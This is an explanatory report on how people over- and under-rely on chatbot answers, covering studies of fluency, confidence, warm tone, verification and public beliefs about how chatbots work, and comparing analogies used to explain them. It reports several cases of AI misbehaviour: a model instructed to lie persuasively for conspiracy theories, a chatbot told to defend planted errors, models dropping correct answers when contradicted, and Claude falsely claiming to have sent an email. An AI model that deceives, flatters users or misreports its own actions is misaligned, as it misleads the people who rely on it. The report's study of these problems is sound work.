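A chatbot that invents a deadline or overlooks an emergency does harm only if somebody relies on its answer. A tenant who doubts an invented 14-day deadline, for example, could look up the law and lose nothing. Experiments suggest that people often miss such errors, partly because they judge an answer by qualities that would be good signs of knowledge in a human adviser.

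### Accepting and rejecting answers

Over-reliance means accepting a chatbot's answer when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting an answer that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones:

| | The tenant accepts the answer | The tenant rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The deadline is right** | Appropriate reliance: the claim arrives in time | Under-reliance: the tenant ignores a real deadline and misses it |
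| **The deadline is wrong** | Over-reliance: the tenant follows an invented deadline and claims too late | Appropriate reliance: the tenant looks up the law and finds the real one |

Suppose a chatbot gives the tenant 100 answers, and 90 are right. If the tenant accepts them all, he or she makes 10 mistakes, and rejecting them all makes 90. A tenant who becomes more suspicious of every answer will accept fewer wrong ones but also reject more right ones.

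Even users who trust a chatbot exactly as much as they should need some way to tell which answers to doubt. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, use "calibrated trust" for trust that matches what a system can do. A tenant who knew that the chatbot was right 90% of the time might accept 90 out of 100 answers and reject 10. If the tenant picked those 10 at random, they would on average reject nine right answers and accept nine wrong ones. That is 18 mistakes, compared with 10 if the tenant had accepted every answer.

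Trust also differs from reliance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as an observable action. A tenant may doubt the 14-day figure and still act on it because the advice office is closed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbots that speak for an organisation, separates scepticism (realising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies listed in the review examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. We therefore know more about what people do with wrong answers than about whether they doubted them first.

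### Signs of knowledge that a chatbot can imitate

People who cannot check a statement usually judge its source. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus surveys how people judge familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. A solicitor who explains deposit law clearly, in detail and without hesitating has probably studied it, because it is hard to explain a law that way without knowing it. A chatbot can produce the same kind of explanation whether or not it has the facts.

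A sign of knowledge is useful only if right answers show it more often than wrong ones do:

odds of being right after seeing the sign = odds before × (share of right answers with the sign ÷ share of wrong answers with the sign)

Suppose 70% of what the tenant's friends say about deposits is right, so the odds that an answer is right are 7 to 3. If 80% of their right answers sound fluent but only 40% of their wrong ones do, fluency doubles those odds to 14 to 3, and a fluent answer has an 82% chance of being right. Now suppose a chatbot is also right 70% of the time, but 99% of its answers sound fluent, whether right or wrong. A fluent answer from the chatbot still has only a 70% chance of being right. These figures are invented, but they show how judging answers by their fluency can work well with friends and be useless with a chatbot.

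Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. Accuracy may still have mattered, since users may have marked the eloquent system down for some errors and up for its style. But almost all popular chatbots are eloquent, so their style can hide errors without helping users choose between answers.

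Length can mislead people too. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how accurate language models were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues report that explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete. Three paragraphs on why the tenant's deadline is 14 days may contain no more evidence than a one-line answer.

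Listed sources are more useful because the tenant can open them. Blanchard and colleagues found that source citations and noticeable inconsistencies tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers. However, Ryser and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers with references even when the references were invented or irrelevant, and trust fell only when somebody checked them.

An AI's stated confidence is harder to interpret than it seems. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Showing the AI's confidence changed how much people trusted an answer and how accurate they thought it was, but they had very different ideas of what the confidence meant. Both confidence and sources affected first impressions. These effects disappeared once people learned whether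 the answer was correct, but users who ask an ordinary question may never find out.

A known brand could also make an answer seem more credible. A traveller who asks the chatbot on an airline's website about bereavement fares can reasonably assume that it speaks for the airline. The brand is some evidence of accuracy, because the company has the right policy on file and may have to pay for mistakes, as Air Canada did. But the traveller can't tell from the brand whether the chatbot used that policy to write the answer. Blanchard and colleagues found few direct studies of such chatbots and consider the effect of branding understudied, so nobody yet knows how much a brand increases people's belief in a chatbot's answers.

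Chatbots can be persuasive even when they argue for something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans, who each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower belief, and they found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who talked to the misleading version rated it as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who talked to the truthful one.

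The experiments tested deliberate persuasion, which differs from ordinary hallucination, and they found some advantages for accurate information. Large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. Still, the experiments give little reason to expect a false answer to sound false.

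### How wrong advice removes doubt

Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro studied how wrong answers from an AI affect people's own uncertainty. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, according to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian technology site. Participants could answer or decline to answer six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could consult Step 3.5 Flash, a Chinese language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

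When no money was at stake, the combined results were:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 |

Without AI, people did badly but seemed to know it, since their confidence was close to their accuracy. With a chatbot that answered when it should have said "I don't know", their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 67 points. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 3%. In another, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the share of questions declined fell from 35% to 1%.

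Some of these people would not have answered correctly anyway, and with AI they gave a wrong answer instead of leaving a blank. That cannot explain the whole result, because the group with AI answered more questions and still got fewer right. Some people must have abandoned a correct answer, or never looked for one, because the AI offered a different answer. The researchers suggest that when the AI's answer is fluent and definite, people feel they need to know less before committing to an answer.

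Putting money at stake helped somewhat. In some experiments, people could win or lose 10 cents on each answer, under the same scoring rule as AA-Omniscience. They consulted the AI less, overruled it more often and gave more correct answers, but they still did considerably worse than people without AI.

### How people work with planted errors

Most of these experiments record only the final answer, but Liu and colleagues also recorded how people worked. They asked 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, to do three kinds of task with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each exercise and could search the web.

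The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers. The summary contained 11 altered details. For example, it said that sneezing flushes out cells, while the original article said particulates. The travel advice contained 20 errors, including wrong admission prices and attractions that were not in Copenhagen. The chatbot could also recommend matches for use on the moon because there is no oxygen there, although matches cannot burn without an oxygen supply. It had instructions to defend its errors if questioned.

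Liu and colleagues then compared how many errors ended up in people's work with their clicks, scrolling, typing and copying:

- **Copying:** When planning the trip, people who relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited the text. People who relied on it less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the result.
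- **Reading the task:** Some people began by reading the instructions or the article without the chatbot. This pattern never appeared among those who relied on it heavily.
- **Returning to the answer:** In the ranking task, heavy users went back to the chatbot before placing each item. Others read its answer once and then finished the ranking themselves.

The researchers also noticed a small group who paused for a long time, typed a question to the chatbot, and then accepted its ranking anyway. These people may well have been sceptical, but they took their doubts to the chatbot itself. The tenant who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" runs the same risk, although an ordinary chatbot, unlike the one in the study, has not been instructed to defend a planted error.

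The link between copying and over-reliance comes partly from how over-reliance was measured. Liu and colleagues counted the planted errors that remained in the summary or travel plan, so anyone who pasted a whole paragraph was bound to include more of them. The experiment also cannot show that reading the task first prevents errors, since careful people may both read the task first and avoid errors. The researchers told participants they might receive less money if they didn't use the chatbot and take the work seriously, which may have made some reluctant to ignore the chatbot.

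### Who checks, and what warmth does

People can now consult a chatbot and a search engine side by side, which should make errors easier to catch. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a web search. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, but the chatbot chose the *Anopheles* mosquito, which seems plausible if the reader overlooks the word "single".

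A browser extension recorded which pages people opened. Among them, 82 consulted ordinary web pages for all six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look. Checking was mostly a personal habit, and whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference to whether they looked.

The researchers also looked at which people chose the correct answer:

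| Characteristic | When the chatbot was right | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted chatbots more | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Felt more familiar with the topic | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Thought the question was harder for a chatbot | Less accurate | More accurate |
| Knew more about chatbots and AI | No clear difference | More accurate |

The first three characteristics made people more likely to accept all answers or to reject all answers, so each helped with either right or wrong answers and hurt with the other. Feeling familiar with a topic did not protect people, probably because it is easy to agree with a wrong answer about a subject you half know. Only people who knew more about chatbots were better at rejecting wrong answers without being clearly worse at accepting right ones. But they rated their own knowledge, and something else about them may explain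 the result.

Opening ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate overall. This reflects how the researchers designed the questions. They chose topics on which online sources conflict or are easy to misread, and took the wrong options from common misleading search results. A tenant who opens a government page about deposits is much more likely to find the right answer.

The experiment also tested the effect of a warm tone. Half the participants used a chatbot that began with "Amazing question!" and added emojis and friendly phrases to otherwise identical information. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people would agree with it were about twice as high for the warm version, though the true increase could be anywhere from very small to fourfold. People who used the warm version were not significantly less accurate. More agreement with wrong answers doesn't necessarily lower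 accuracy, because with four options, someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer can still pick another wrong one.

Other experiments disagree about whether a friendly manner makes people believe wrong answers. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Penn State researchers found a conversational style made people more likely to trust a chatbot even when it was wrong. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, conclude from a difficult quiz that a polite chatbot made people less susceptible to its errors. A chatbot can be polite without being warm or praising the question, so the effect may depend on the kind of friendliness. The larger risk could come from training, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to sound warm made them wrong more often.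 A user of such a model would meet more errors and might also be more willing to accept them.

### What people do after meeting a hallucination

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 82% had heard of hallucinations and 68% said they had encountered one. Another 14% were not sure. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected," which is a sensible answer because people can report only the errors they caught.

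In the survey, 49% of respondents said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% said their trust had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some of the last group had not known about the problem until they saw an example in the survey. "Now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure," one of them wrote. Others said they had lost a naive confidence over time and questioned answers more.

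Some of the 49% had been sceptical from the start, so they were not necessarily complacent. A person who already expects one answer in ten to be wrong has no reason to trust a chatbot less after finding an error. About 11% of participants said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted the chatbot completely when a mistake would not matter, but only 70% to 80% when the information had to be correct. Another relied on it for everyday purchases but would never do so for important questions on an unfamiliar subject.

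Adjusting trust to the stakes is better than trusting or distrusting everything, but it is unclear how many people do this, because the survey recorded only what people said about their trust and did not track how they used later answers. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and emails, so the participants may have known more about AI than most users. Many non-expert users might not recognise a hallucination, and so would not learn from it.

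### People who distrust chatbots

These surveys suggest that the public does not simply believe whatever a chatbot writes. Only 3% of Ryser and colleagues' participants expressed unrestricted trust. In the research that Augenstein describes, people were sceptical of medical answers whether or not they saw sources or a confidence level. Earlier work that Ryser and colleagues cite found that people consider language models less reliable than search engines for health questions.

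People who say they distrust AI do not always check its output. Ryser and colleagues also cite an international study by the consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. Some of that output was probably harmless, such as a reworded email. But over half of the employees reported making mistakes at work by relying on AI too much.

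People can also distrust correct answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived difficulty cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 85% and the odds of accepting a right one almost as much, by about 79%. Yazan and colleagues also cite research in which some people rejected a model's predictions even though the model was substantially more accurate than humans.

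Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, perhaps because it leaves less evidence. A lawyer who cites an invented case may end up in a database of court decisions, but nobody keeps a list of people who ignored good advice from a chatbot. Under-reliance can do just as much harm. If a chatbot advises a woman to call an ambulance for her father and she dismisses the advice as overcautious, he may die of a heart attack.

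### Experiments in which the AI is wrong by design

The experiments with planted or expected errors share a weakness. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model nearly always got wrong, so anyone who relied on it was bound to do badly. PCWPlus notes that the effect might differ on tasks where AI is usually right. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot was wrong half the time. They had planned to use questions that earlier chatbots had answered badly, but current models got most of them right, so they had to write five of the six themselves.

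Accepting every answer looks foolish when half of them are wrong. It looks more reasonable in ordinary use. In OpenAI's test on a sample of real conversations, GPT-5 made a major factual error in 4.8% of its answers when it reasoned first. Somebody who accepted all of them would have avoided a major error about 95% of the time, without spending an evening checking. How often a chatbot misleads its users depends on both figures:

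share of answers that mislead = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that people accept

The laboratory tasks help to estimate the share of wrong answers that people accept, but they don't show how often people are misled in everyday use, because they contain an artificially high share of wrong answers. If people accept 80% of wrong answers, 40% of all answers will mislead them when half are wrong, but only 4% will when 5% are wrong.

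It is hard to say whether people would accept more or fewer wrong answers at home than in an experiment. They have more to lose there than in a film quiz, which may make them more careful, as a small payment did for Marcoccia and colleagues' participants. They may also know something relevant, as when a tenant in Leeds wonders why an answer refers to "your state". On the other hand, a user who has received 19 correct answers in a row has little reason to suspect the twentieth, and people at home aren't watching for planted errors as participants in an experiment might be.

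A more realistic experiment would have people ask a chatbot about their own affairs and let it be wrong only as often as it usually is. At an error rate of 5%, each participant would have to ask about 60 questions to get three wrong answers, compared with six questions in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. The researchers would also need to know the right answer to every question, including what a particular landlord owes a particular tenant.

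## How the limits are explained to people without technical training

A tenant who thinks a chatbot looks up the law in a database has a good reason to trust the deadline it gives, because databases do not invent entries. Many people believe this. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed the public data and found that 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the intended answer, that it uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next.

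### What people already believe

Using a chatbot does not seem to correct the belief that its answers come from a database. Among regular users, 27% chose the intended answer and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. A retrieved answer and a newly generated one would look the same on the screen, so experience gives people little reason to change their minds. They knew slightly more about training. 39% answered that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers wrote rules for it and 23% thought people typed in answers to millions of questions.

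The survey may overstate the confusion a little, because many chatbots search the web before they answer, and some people who chose the database may have had that in mind. Even then, a chatbot writes new text about the pages it finds rather than retrieving an exact answer.

Most people do know that chatbots make mistakes. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025. The remaining respondents in each row neither agreed nor disagreed:

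| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A definitive answer from AI might still be wrong | 74% | 5% |
| AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question | 66% | 9% |
| I have seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real | 53% | 22% |
| I know what people mean by AI "hallucinating" | 40% | 38% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI will always tell the truth | 18% | 51% |
| AI with an internet connection never makes things up | 9% | 68% |

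In the same survey, 26% agreed that generative AI can distinguish what is true from what is false.

The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they cannot show how many Americans both expect errors and believe that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. But anyone who does both will expect the wrong kinds of errors. A database gives a wrong answer when an entry is old or someone typed it incorrectly, and it returns nothing when it has no entry. That person would therefore expect a chatbot to find nothing when asked about an obscure tribunal, although chatbots are most likely to invent answers about obscure subjects.

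CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* draws on interviews with people in the United States and India who use chatbots at least weekly and follow the news. They had no clear vocabulary for what a chatbot does, so they used words such as "thinking" and "reading". Some meant these words only as shorthand, but others concluded that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, and so must have reported them accurately. One American saw no need to check, reasoning that "you can always double check".

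The interviewees also disagreed about bias. One Indian user called chatbots "nothing but a library", and an American thought they could not be biased because they "don't have an opinion". Others worried that a chatbot might secretly promote products. The American public also seems divided. In Verasight's *Americans are split on whether generative AI is neutral* (2025), a survey of 1,000 people, 39% said generative AI is not a neutral tool, 35% said it is, and 26% were unsure.

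CNTI did not measure how common these views were, and some of its corrections go too far. It states that chatbots do not answer by reasoning, although many now work through a problem in steps before they reply. It also describes false statements as "mathematically inevitable" with current technology, a conclusion that Kalai and colleagues reject because a model can decline to answer.

How people picture a chatbot also affects how they interpret a strange answer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on nonsensical replies. People with a background in computer science, or long experience of language models, treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model was acting on its own, and found it uncanny or frightening. Public messages can encourage such beliefs. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions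 Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues found that a short video presenting language models as companions led people to credit them with more mental abilities.

### Four cases for testing an explanation

Most explanations for the public compare a chatbot to something familiar. A good comparison should lead people to expect what chatbots do, including in these four cases:

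- **The capital:** A user asks for the capital of France, and the chatbot correctly answers Paris.
- **The birthday:** A user asks for the birthday of somebody whose birthday nobody has published, and the chatbot gives a date.
- **The proof:** A user sets a hard mathematical problem, and the chatbot proves the result correctly.
- **The objection:** The chatbot gives a right answer, the user says it is wrong, and the chatbot apologises and changes it.

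Language models have won gold medals in mathematics competitions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up most of its right answers when contradicted.

### Autocomplete

The most common comparison for a chatbot is probably the phone keyboard that suggests "you" after "thank". It describes pretraining well. "The capital of France is" nearly always continues with "Paris", and "She was born on" continues with a date whether or not the model has the right one. The comparison also partly explains why a chatbot apologizes when a user objects, since an apology often follows a complaint.

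Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that "autocomplete" describes how a model first learns, not what the finished product can do. The word can wrongly suggest that a chatbot produces only short, familiar phrases, as a phone keyboard does. Later training changes which continuations are likely, and tools add further abilities. GeneGPT, for example, connected an existing language model to online genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. It still predicted the next word, but some of the words it predicted were requests to a database.

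Kalai and colleagues have a different objection, to blaming invented birthdays on the fact that a chatbot writes one word at a time. The order of writing makes no difference to the statistics. Imagine a program that picks whole sentences about a stranger:

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| She was born in Leeds | 60% |
| She was born on 3 March | 30% |
| She was born on 9 May | 10% |

A program that writes piece by piece can produce the same mixture. After "She was born", it continues with "on" 40% of the time, and after "on" it continues with "3 March" 75% of the time, so it writes "on 3 March" 30% of the time, as before. Both programs invent a birthday in 40% of their sentences, because both have learned that sentences about people often contain one.

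Kalai and colleagues accept the comparison between language models and autocomplete, but object to treating autocomplete as the cause of hallucination. In the *Nature* version of their paper, they use autocomplete to introduce pretraining and warn that a model should be expected to invent dates before it receives later training.

### A student guessing in an exam

Kalai and colleagues prefer to compare a chatbot to a student in a written exam who does not know an answer but might gain a mark by guessing. The student may bluff with "30 September" when "some time in autumn" would be more honest. The comparison fits the examples of the capital, the birthday and the proof, since a strong student can solve hard problems and still guess at a date. It also presents the marking scheme as one cause that people can change.

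However, students usually know when they are bluffing, and most would admit it if a friend asked afterwards, so a user who thinks of a chatbot as a student in an exam may expect "Are you sure?" to produce a confession. Students also learn outside school that bluffing has consequences, whereas the researchers describe models as always in test-taking mode. The comparison fits less well when a user objects to a chatbot's answer, because nobody argues with a student during a written exam. An oral exam in which a nervous candidate gives way to a frowning examiner would be closer.

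### A parrot

The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Stochastic means partly random, and they argued that a model stitches together pieces of language without reference to their meaning. Lin points out that this was one part of a broader criticism, which also covered the size of the models, the sources of their training text and the harm that human-like text can do. People have since come to use the phrase as a complete description of chatbots.

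The parrot comparison is useful because it shows that fluent speech does not prove understanding. It also fits the example of naming a capital, which is like repeating a phrase the parrot has heard many times. A parrot that echoes its owner is also a little like a chatbot that gives in when a user objects. But a real parrot repeats what it has heard, so people may expect a chatbot to copy text, not to make up a false birthday, and they would certainly not expect it to produce a proof.

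The comparison can also suggest that right answers are luck. In Fortune (2023), Bender said that when a model's text happens to be correct, "that is by chance". Chatbots nearly always get capital cities right and birthdays that aren't publicly listed wrong, so this claim would be false if it meant that right and wrong answers were equally hard to predict. Bender may have meant only that nothing in the process aims at truth, which is close to the charge that chatbots produce bullshit. Bender also predicted that as models improved, the remaining errors would be more obscure and harder for readers to notice, and this prediction has held up well.

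### A blurry copy of the web

In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to "a blurry JPEG" of the web. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail. A model's weights similarly hold far less information than the text it was trained on, and Lin also describes them as a lossy compression of that text. Of the six comparisons, this one best explains why models retain common facts and lose rare ones. Paris appears so often in the text that the model retains facts about it, but it may lose a birthday mentioned in only one obituary.

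Someone who knows only the comparison to a blurry photograph might expect a chatbot's errors to be vague, but a wrong birthday looks as precise as a right one. The comparison also suggests that every answer is a poorer version of something already on the web, which doesn't account for a birthday that nobody ever published or for a new proof. Lin mentions AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes solutions and another program scores them. On 67 mathematical problems, it found the best known solution in most cases and improved on several. Models do sometimes repeat famous passages word for word, but most of their text recombines patterns from many sources. A chatbot may also change its answer when the user disagrees, which a photograph can't do.

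### A keen junior assistant

The Gradient Institute advises people to treat AI more as "a capable assistant that needs supervision" than as an authority. This comparison is the only one of the six that fully fits the objection, because a junior employee who wants to please may defer to the boss even when the boss is wrong. It also encourages users to explain the task properly, which would have helped the tenant in Leeds.

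A sensible junior who couldn't find someone's birthday would say so, though, and few people would expect a junior to solve a problem that nobody else in the office could. A junior also learns from correction, whereas a chatbot keeps a correction only for the current conversation, unless the app saves it or the company later uses the conversation for training. The NHS library page doesn't make this difference clear when it advises staff to point out errors because "tools learn from prompts too".

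The picture of a chatbot as an assistant also assumes that the user knows enough to supervise it, which a non-expert often doesn't. A tenant who knows no tenancy law, for example, cannot supervise an assistant's work on it. Even experts may supervise badly, as in the 2024 trial where doctors gained little from consulting GPT-4. Lin describes a later trial with the same cases, in which the doctor and the model assessed each case separately before the model combined their views. Doctors in that trial scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources.

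### A search engine

Few experts recommend comparing a chatbot to a search engine, but the comparison is close to what 45% of Americans already believe. It has become more accurate as chatbots have gained web search, and it rightly suggests that an answer should have a source people can open. But it also wrongly suggests that the answer already exists somewhere in the form the user reads. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can make up a date for an unpublished birthday, produce a proof that nobody has written, and change its answer when the user objects.

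### How the comparisons perform

The table shows whether somebody who had only one of these pictures would expect each result:

| Picture | Capital | Birthday | Proof | Objection | Main false expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | It can write only familiar phrases |
| Student in an exam | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | It will admit to guessing if asked |
| Parrot | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | It only repeats, and is right by luck |
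| Blurry copy of the web | Yes | Partly | No | No | Its errors will look vague |
| Junior assistant | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | It will learn from correction |
| Search engine | Yes | No | No | No | It will find nothing if nothing exists |

Some of these verdicts are debatable, but the picture of the exam student fits best overall and that of the search engine fits worst. All six pictures fit the question about the capital, so someone who tries a chatbot on easy questions will find their picture confirmed, whichever one they started with.

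The comparisons to autocomplete, a parrot and a blurry copy all fail to account for the proof, largely because they describe a model that has only been pretrained. The comparisons to a student and an assistant do better, but they make the chatbot sound like a person who knows when they are bluffing or can learn on the job. Lin recommends describing what a system can reliably do, without treating its fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires, though such a description is harder to remember than a comparison to a parrot.

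Lin also separates three places where a chatbot's information can be: the weights, the text of the current conversation, and outside sources such as web pages or saved notes about the user. Most people can follow this, and it helps explain where a particular fact in an answer could have come from, which the comparisons do not.

### What guides and help pages cover

Published explanations differ in how much attention they give to hallucination, bias and lack of judgement. Besides the Gradient Institute's guide from July 2026 and the NHS page, two examples from universities are University of Calgary's *AI Literacy Explained* (2025), a one-page handout, and a chapter by Jarrette and Daly, in *AI Literacy*, from an open textbook on misinformation:

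| Explanation | Hallucination | Bias | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Institute | Next-word prediction, with examples and advice | Stereotypes from human writing, mostly in images | Sycophancy and missing context, spread over several tips |
| NHS | A few sentences | Six named kinds of bias, and false balance | Only that AI can reinforce what a user already believes |
| University of Calgary | Wrong guesses about words | Bias in the training data, which prediction can worsen | Sycophancy only |
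| Jarrette and Daly | Filling in blanks, with a long example | Prejudice, stereotypes and cultural bias from the web | Not covered |

All four explain hallucination differently. The NHS traces it to gaps and errors in the training data. Gaps do matter, but a reader could wrongly conclude that better data would solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues have shown that a model trained on error-free text still has to guess some facts. The University of Calgary says that AI makes "a very, very good guess about the best words to use". This is easy to grasp, but it doesn't help the reader tell a correct answer, such as Paris, from an invented birthday, because both are guesses in this sense.

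Jarrette and Daly give the most instructive example. While checking a quotation for their book, they found that chatbots attributed it to Ernest Hemingway, as most websites do. When they asked where Hemingway had written it, the chatbots replied that there was no evidence he had. When they asked who did write it, the chatbots made up an answer. ChatGPT named the wrong Sheldon and a text that does not exist. Jarrette and Daly found the quotation in an 1897 book by the lecturer W. L. Sheldon. A student who follows the story learns that repeating other people's mistakes and making up new ones are separate problems with chatbots.

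The explanations mostly attribute bias to the training data. The NHS adds that programmers' decisions can introduce bias, but the other three trace it only to what people have written. Bias can also be added later, as in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Lin reports that its official app refuses questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or Taiwan's political status, or gives the government's view. This behaviour comes partly from training after pretraining and partly from filters that interrupt or overwrite answers. Outside groups have retrained the model to answer such questions without losing its ability to reason. A reader who had learned only that "the internet is biased" would not expect the company or its government to have shaped an answer.

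These explanations cover lack of judgement less often than the other limits. When they do cover it, they usually describe sycophancy, which has a name and is easy to illustrate with a story. The Gradient Institute goes further, warning readers not to assume that AI has their full context and noting that it rarely challenges their thinking. None of the four explanations gives an example of a chatbot answering the question as asked when the situation called for something else.

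This may be because a failure of judgement is hard to show. An invented book title looks absurd once somebody checks it, but an accurate comparison of antacids contains no error to point out. The woman whose father had a tight chest could follow the usual advice and check every statement about the tablets, find them all correct, and still not call an ambulance.

The companies' help pages also concentrate on false statements. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists wrong dates and definitions, fabricated quotations and references, and overconfident answers to ambiguous or complex questions. The last of these comes close to judgement, since a chatbot may need to ask what an ambiguous question means before answering it. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* mentions outdated training data and authoritative-looking quotations with no basis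 in fact. Anthropic's *Claude is producing links that don’t work* is unusual in covering a chatbot's errors about itself. It explains that Claude can "hallucinate its capabilities", for example by falsely claiming to have sent an email.

Most users probably never open these pages, but they do see the notice under Claude's chat window that Claude is AI and can make mistakes. Three quarters of Americans already know this. The notice doesn't explain that Claude is more likely to get an obscure date wrong than a capital city, or that an answer can mislead without containing a mistake.

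Some explanations make chatbots sound weaker than they are. Baylor University Libraries' *What is hallucination (in models like ChatGPT)?* tells readers that these models lack the logical reasoning to tell whether what they write makes sense. Lin found a similar claim in the policies of two academic publishers, which say that such systems cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin suggests asking instead which tasks a system performs reliably. A student who reads that chatbots cannot reason and then watches one solve a difficult problem may reasonably stop believing the rest of the warning. Official guidance can also overstate what chatbots can do. According to research that Lin cites, UNESCO's guidance on generative AI describes models with metaphors that make them sound like people.

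### A model explanation

A short explanation for the public should fit all four test cases and cover all three limits. It should also avoid comparisons that suggest either a mindless copier or a person. The following version takes about 120 words, which is too long for a line under a chat window but short enough for a leaflet or the first screen of an app:

> A chatbot writes answers using patterns it learned from a vast amount of text. People then trained it to give answers that users like and that are correct where possible. It may also search the web. It is usually right about widely known facts and can solve some very hard problems. But when it lacks a fact, it may invent one and state it just as confidently. Its answers can also favour one country, group or opinion, even if every sentence is true. It works from the details you give it, and if you leave out the most important one, it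 may not ask for it. If you tell it that it is wrong, it may give up a correct answer, and asking whether it is sure does not prove the answer right or wrong.

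## Whether warnings and lessons change what people do

A tenant who has read an explanation like this one knows that a chatbot may invent a deadline, but may still not look the deadline up. Researchers have tested four ways to make people more careful: a standing disclaimer under the chat window, expressions of doubt in the answer itself, a button or other tool for checking, and lessons about the limits of chatbots before people use one.

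Any of these should lower acceptance of wrong answers without lowering acceptance of right ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measure this with a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of right advice that people accept ÷ share of wrong advice that people accept

A ratio of 1 means that people accept right and wrong advice equally often. These invented figures compare two kinds of warning:

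| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| A warning that makes people doubt everything | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| A warning that helps people spot errors | 90% | 45% | 2.0 |

Suppose a chatbot gets nine in ten answers right. In every 100 answers, the warning that makes people doubt everything would stop a user from accepting two or three wrong ones, but it would also lead them to reject 27 right ones. The warning would still look successful in an experiment that showed people only wrong answers.

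### A disclaimer under every answer

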